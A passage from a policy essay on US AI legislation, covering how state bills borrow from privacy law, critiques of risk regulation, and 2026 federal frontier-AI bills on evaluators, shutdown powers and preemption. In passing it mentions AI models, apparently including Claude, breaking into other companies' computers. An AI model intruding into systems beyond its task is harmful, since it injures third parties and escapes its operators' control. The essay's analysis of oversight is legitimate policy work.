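NCSL counts almost five times as many bills as the Future of Privacy Forum for the same year, mainly because the two counts have different purposes. The Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and agriculture. The Forum calculates that only about 30 per cent of NCSL's bills put obligations on industry, compared with 76 per cent of its own.

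Even the number of "private-sector" bills depends on how the category is defined. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that NCSL counted 589 in 2025, up from 86 in 2023, but the Forum found only 295 bills on NCSL's list that obliged companies to do anything. Many of the rest create no rules for anyone. Langehennig and Roney classify a quarter of their AI bills as purely procedural, such as those that set up a task force or order a study.

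Rules about titles and versions also affect which bills are counted. New York passed its 2025 law on companion chatbots as part of the state budget. The Future of Privacy Forum lists it as an enacted AI law, but Pham and colleagues drop any bill with "budget" in its title, so their sample probably lacks it. AGORA includes the month of enactment in its name for SB 53, which helps readers tell versions apart but makes its entries a poor count of separate bills.

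None of these trackers records which older law a bill draws on. The closest count is in the University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), for which students sorted NCSL's bills by theme. They put 113 bills, about 11 per cent, in a group that uses existing laws on unfair and deceptive practices to regulate AI. Of these, 27 deal with housing and rentals, the largest group for any single sector. The data are preliminary, and the students classified each bill's approach without comparing its wording with any statute.

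There is no similar count for privacy law. The Future of Privacy Forum puts under 2 per cent of its bills in a privacy category, but that category covers bills on how AI systems handle personal data. The Forum files Connecticut's Senate Bill 1295, which wrote rules on automated decisions into the state's privacy act, under automated decision-making.

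## Does copying help or hurt AI oversight?

The borrowed provisions vary in how strong the evidence of borrowing is, how well they suit AI, and whether anyone fixed their faults in time.

| Provision | Source statute | Evidence of borrowing | Fit with the AI harm | Did anyone repair a mismatch before the law took effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, Colorado 2024 | State privacy act | Similar structure | Partial: covers groups but prescribes no test | No; the replacement dropped the assessment |
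| Definition of "consumer", Colorado 2026 | State privacy act | Express citation | Good | Yes; legislators added employees and job applicants |
| Definition of "consumer", Virginia 2025 | State privacy act | Matching wording | Poor for workers | No; senators had a warning, and the governor vetoed the bill |
| "Controlling factor" test, Workday model bill | None shown | Similar structure to GDPR tests | Poor | Partly; California and Connecticut lowered the threshold, but neither bill passed |
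| Cure period and ban on private suits, Texas | State privacy act | Matching wording in places | Good for missing notices, poor for injuries | Partly; violations that can't be cured carry higher penalties |
| Defence for following NIST's framework | Ohio's data breach defence | Similar structure | Poor: nobody can measure compliance | No; Colorado later dropped it, and Texas has a version in force |
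| Duty to report discrimination, Colorado 2024 | Breach notification law | Matching but common wording | Poor: discrimination has no clear date | No; the replacement dropped the duty |
| Incident reports, California SB 53 | Medical reporting, not breach law | Legislative documents | Poor for near misses | No |
| Notice that a chatbot is software, California SB 243 | Consumer protection law | Shared standard terms | Poor for openly artificial companions | Partly; the same law requires crisis protocols |
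| Definitions, federal AI Civil Rights Act | 2022 federal privacy bill | Confirmed by the model bill's drafters | Mostly good | Partly; the exclusion of employee data went, a circular definition stayed, and the bill never passed |
| Review of automated decisions, Brazil | Data protection law | Citation in the bill | Better than the original | Yes, in the Senate's text, which is not yet law |

Most of the mismatches arise because the older laws protect a known person who can look after herself once she has the facts. For example, a rejected rental applicant can't tell from her own file that a score disadvantages her whole group, and telling a teenager that his AI companion is software doesn't make him safer if he already knows.

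The drafters' changes matter more than how closely they copied. Colorado and Virginia took the same definition of "consumer" from their privacy acts, but only Colorado added workers to it.

Some of the worst faults originated in the AI laws themselves. SB 53, for example, counts a theft of model weights as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

### Why legislators copy

State legislators often work in short sessions, on many subjects, with few staff. *Against AI Half Measures* (Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this, though it criticises much of what they produce. A sponsor in that position can copy a definition of personal data from an existing act in minutes, while writing a new one might take weeks and leave gaps that earlier drafters had already found.

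Companies also save work if they can reuse an assessment or notice they already write for another law, as Colorado's two AI acts allow in some cases.

Copied text has also helped a bill become law. New York's governor threatened to veto the RAISE Act, then signed it once legislators accepted much of California's wording. But Virginia's governor vetoed a bill even though it was full of familiar definitions.

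Companies and their lawyers know the vocabulary of state privacy acts well, but judges have had few occasions to rule on it, so the copied wording is less tested than claimed. Connecticut's attorney general did not reach a first settlement under the state's privacy act until 2025, and a settlement doesn't give a court the chance to interpret the act.

### What differences between states cost

States can align their laws without Congress, as they have with privacy. In Francis's 2025 survey, all but one of the comprehensive privacy laws used the Washington framework, although they differ on thresholds, cure periods and the strength of their assessments.

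The best-known estimate of what such differences cost comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022) projected that a fifty-state patchwork could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Only three states had passed comprehensive laws by then, and most later ones have been variations on one text. The figure also doesn't isolate the cost of inconsistency, because businesses would presumably pay part of it even if every state passed the same act.

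California's Department of Justice commissioned a different estimate in 2019. The consultants, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, put the initial cost of complying with the state's privacy act at about $55 billion. That figure covers one state's law and doesn't include the cost of conflicts with other states' laws. California was about to enforce the act, so it had less reason than an industry-funded group to exaggerate the cost, but the consultants made their forecast before companies had complied.

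Neither figure measures how much companies would save if legislators copied existing statutes into AI laws. The savings would also be uneven. A firm that sells tenant-screening scores in thirty states gains a great deal if all thirty use the same definitions, while a landlord who operates only in Colorado gains little, except perhaps cheaper scores.

### The problems that come with risk regulation

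Many of these provisions rely on risk regulation, which tries to reduce the chance of harm in advance, for instance through impact assessments and audits. Liability law, by contrast, lets injured people sue afterwards. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski calls risk regulation a "legal transplant" and argues that it brings "policy baggage", meaning problems already seen in other fields.

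One problem with risk regulation is that it tends to assume people will use the technology. An assessment covers how to make a hiring score less harmful, but seldom whether an employer should score applicants at all. Risk regulation also works better on harms that are easy to measure, such as a gap between two groups' pass rates, than on harms that are hard to measure, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

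Kaminski also warns that risk regulation can make policy decisions look technical. The landlord in the Colorado example does this when it records its gap in pass rates as an acceptable risk. How much inequality to accept to reduce unpaid rent is a political and moral choice, and under Colorado's 2024 act the landlord could have made it in a confidential document.

Her last objection is that risk regulation usually doesn't compensate people who have already been harmed. The light version common in AI law also lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. A company learns that its precautions were inadequate when victims win damages, but it learns nothing from filing an assessment that nobody reads.

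Legislators who choose risk regulation still have to choose a version of it, and Kaminski identifies at least four:

- quantitative risk assessment, which American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s;
- democratic oversight, as in the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study and publish a project's likely effects;
- a British approach, in which regulators direct their staff and enforcement towards the largest risks;
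- enterprise risk management, in which an organisation manages its own risks, as NIST's framework advises.

The impact assessment in Colorado's 2024 AI law was closest to enterprise risk management. If it had followed the model of environmental review, tenants could have read a landlord's assessment and objected to the tenant-screening score before the landlord used it.

Kaminski's argument is about the choice of legal tool, so it would apply equally to an assessment a legislature wrote from scratch. The tool did not begin in privacy law either. She describes the GDPR as combining risk regulation with individual rights, and the draft EU AI Act as building on product safety rules. An American AI bill that copies its assessment from a privacy act may therefore be copying something privacy legislators had already borrowed.

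### Half measures

Hartzog, Richards and two co-authors make a more directly political argument. One co-author, Jordan Francis of the Future of Privacy Forum, also wrote the survey of privacy laws, and he gives the essay's views as his own. The essay defines a half measure as one that is "not forceful or decisive enough" for the risks of AI. Such measures are often procedural, narrow or hard to enforce.

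The four approaches discussed are transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, standards that companies set for themselves, and rights that leave individuals to protect themselves. Transparency alone doesn't fix anything. A system that works equally well for every group can still manipulate or harm all of them, and an ethics board without authority can't change a product.

Their case against individual control draws on some thirty years of privacy law. They argue that control over one's own data has proved an illusion, which designers can exploit by steering people towards the choices companies prefer. They add that industry has used audits and assessments to turn data protection into "a managerial box-checking exercise". This is the strongest reason to distrust the template, because it concerns how companies behaved under the statutes that AI laws copy. However, it rests largely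 on earlier legal scholarship rather than counts of what particular assessments changed.

The essay calls these tools necessary to begin governing data, but criticizes laws that contain little else. Its alternatives are duties of loyalty and care, rules on design, bans on the most dangerous uses, and private lawsuits.

### What defenders can answer

Risk regulation can address a weakness of lawsuits. Kaminski herself notes that AI arguably strains the traditional liability model. A rejected tenant won't sue over a pattern she can't see. An assessment can reveal that pattern before anyone is turned away, if the law requires the right comparison and someone outside the company reads the result.

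Defenders of copying can also point out that a law may combine both approaches. Colorado's 2024 act required both an assessment and reasonable care, a duty that Hartzog and colleagues recommend as one remedy. But its replacement dropped both requirements and kept notices, corrections and individual review. Industry opposition explains this change better than copying does, although the change shows how easily legislators can remove a law's binding parts while keeping the familiar ones.

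Critics also fear that a weak law makes a stronger one less likely, because legislators feel they have done enough. Privacy law offers some support for this, since eight states still have privacy acts with a permanent right to cure. But chatbot laws began mostly with notices, and within about a year California had required independent audits and New York had banned categories of features for children. Publicity about injured teenagers probably contributed more to this change than anything in the earlier laws.

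### Uniformity, the template and correction

People who argue about copying often mix three separate questions: whether states should have the same law, whether that law should be based on privacy law, and whether legislatures correct what they copy.

The argument for uniform state laws is mostly about cost, and it applies equally to text that isn't copied from privacy statutes. Thirty states could draft a strong shared requirement to test hiring software as easily as a weak one. They could also share definitions but differ on enforcement, and a company that builds one product for the whole country would still keep much of the saving.

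Legislators can reasonably copy privacy law for some purposes, such as correcting a false eviction record. They need other sources for rules on group discrimination or on a model that breaks into another company's computers.

Legislatures do correct copied text, but a warning isn't enough to ensure it. Virginia's senators were warned and still left workers out. Brazil's Senate and the drafters of the AI Civil Rights Act rewrote their sources more thoroughly, but neither text has become law. The clearest correction in an enacted law is Colorado's 2026 definition, which the legislature wrote while revising its own earlier statute.

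Copying also spreads errors more easily than corrections. New York adopted California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and a Massachusetts bill contains it too. If California widens the definition, as OpenAI has asked it to, New York will have to amend its own act separately.

### Federal bills with little privacy law in them

The main federal proposals of 2026 on frontier models show that legislators can start from something other than older statutes. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The 269-page draft included twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI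 oversight bill introduced in House*.

*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes that July version. Large developers would publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest would also hire licensed outside organisations to assess them continuously. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would write the rules and license the assessors. On the same day, two other members introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026).

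Stronger proposals had appeared by December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. A draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October is weaker than any of them.

| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | Power to stop a model | State frontier laws | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Overridden | Leaked; the company promised revisions |
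| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Stronger ones survive | Senator Adam Schiff's bill, announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Stronger ones survive | Discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican |

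State privacy acts have no equivalent of the last two. They don't require a company to get permission before launching a product, and the attorney general usually acts after a violation. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, presumably including break-ins like those by Claude.

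These proposals still borrow, mainly from earlier AI laws and other regulated industries. The July FRONTIER Act used the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations as the three state frontier laws, and similar published frameworks and incident reports. Government evaluators inside a company resemble the federal inspectors who work at nuclear plants and large banks, but only in structure.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) explains why evaluators might need to work inside AI companies. Most outside testers have used a model through an external interface before its release, but some risks depend on how the developer uses and supervises the model internally. The paper proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's and having them publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Chief executives of frontier companies have said they will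 host such assessments. But a company that does so voluntarily can set the terms, which a statute could prevent.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill shows the risk of copying one AI law into another. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's finding that the draft's language mirrors California's SB 53. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Those figures help determine what a developer must plan for and report in California, but the draft would use them to determine when the government may intervene. Thresholds that are high for reporting could be dangerously high for an emergency power, and the added word "imminent" makes intervention harder still.

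Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model, with no instruction to weigh the harm of leaving it available. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

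Another template comes from finance. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a broker-funded regulator that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes the structure as workable but identifies several places where it doesn't fit AI.

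AI oversight rules copied from finance can carry over errors, just as those copied from privacy law can. If AI companies pay their evaluators, the evaluators may be as lenient as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Secrecy is also a problem, because a test of a frontier model might produce a finding that is itself a national security asset, which no inspection of a broker has ever done. Evaluators also have no settled science for these tests, and a certificate issued in March may be of little use if the developer changes the system in April.

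Government evaluators would avoid the financial conflict of interest but would still face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre report to it informally, although the centre is supposed to be independent. Canada's AI act raised a similar concern by giving enforcement to a minister who also promoted the industry.

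None of these bills is close to passing. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September. Bills will expire if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of it would not apply for eighteen months, although the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

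### Inconsistency as a reason to override the states

Supporters of preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same subject, rely heavily on the charge that state AI laws are inconsistent. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called these laws a patchwork, singled out Colorado's act and directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Six months later, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

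EPIC has contested each of these federal moves. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out EPIC's position that only Congress could override state AI laws the way the administration wanted. An executive order can start lawsuits but can't repeal a state statute.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In their summary of the July bill, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors again gave avoiding a patchwork of state laws as a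 reason for national standards.

The charge is weakest against the laws these proposals would displace. According to Hashim, both the July bill and Anthropic's draft would displace frontier laws such as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 but leave child safety laws in place. The three frontier laws share most of their definitions because New York and Illinois followed California. A developer that can report an incident to New York within 72 hours can meet California's ordinary 15-day limit with the same work. Chatbot laws vary much more in their age rules, reminders and bans, yet the proposals would leave many of them in place.

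Supporters of preemption have a better argument about future laws. State laws may diverge, and Hashim expects stronger ones soon. A company might then face an audit in one state and a licensing rule in another. For the same reason, though, preemption would do more to block new protections than to make existing ones consistent.

The December bills take the opposite approach. Representative Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said it left room for states to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). At an event in early December, a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about federal preemption (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption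 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

A federal floor gives companies less certainty than a single national rule, but it lets states fix federal mistakes. If Congress copied SB 53's narrow definition of an incident and displaced state law, California could no longer widen the definition for its own residents. Anthropic's draft would make this worse, because it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a system that "can evolve in time".
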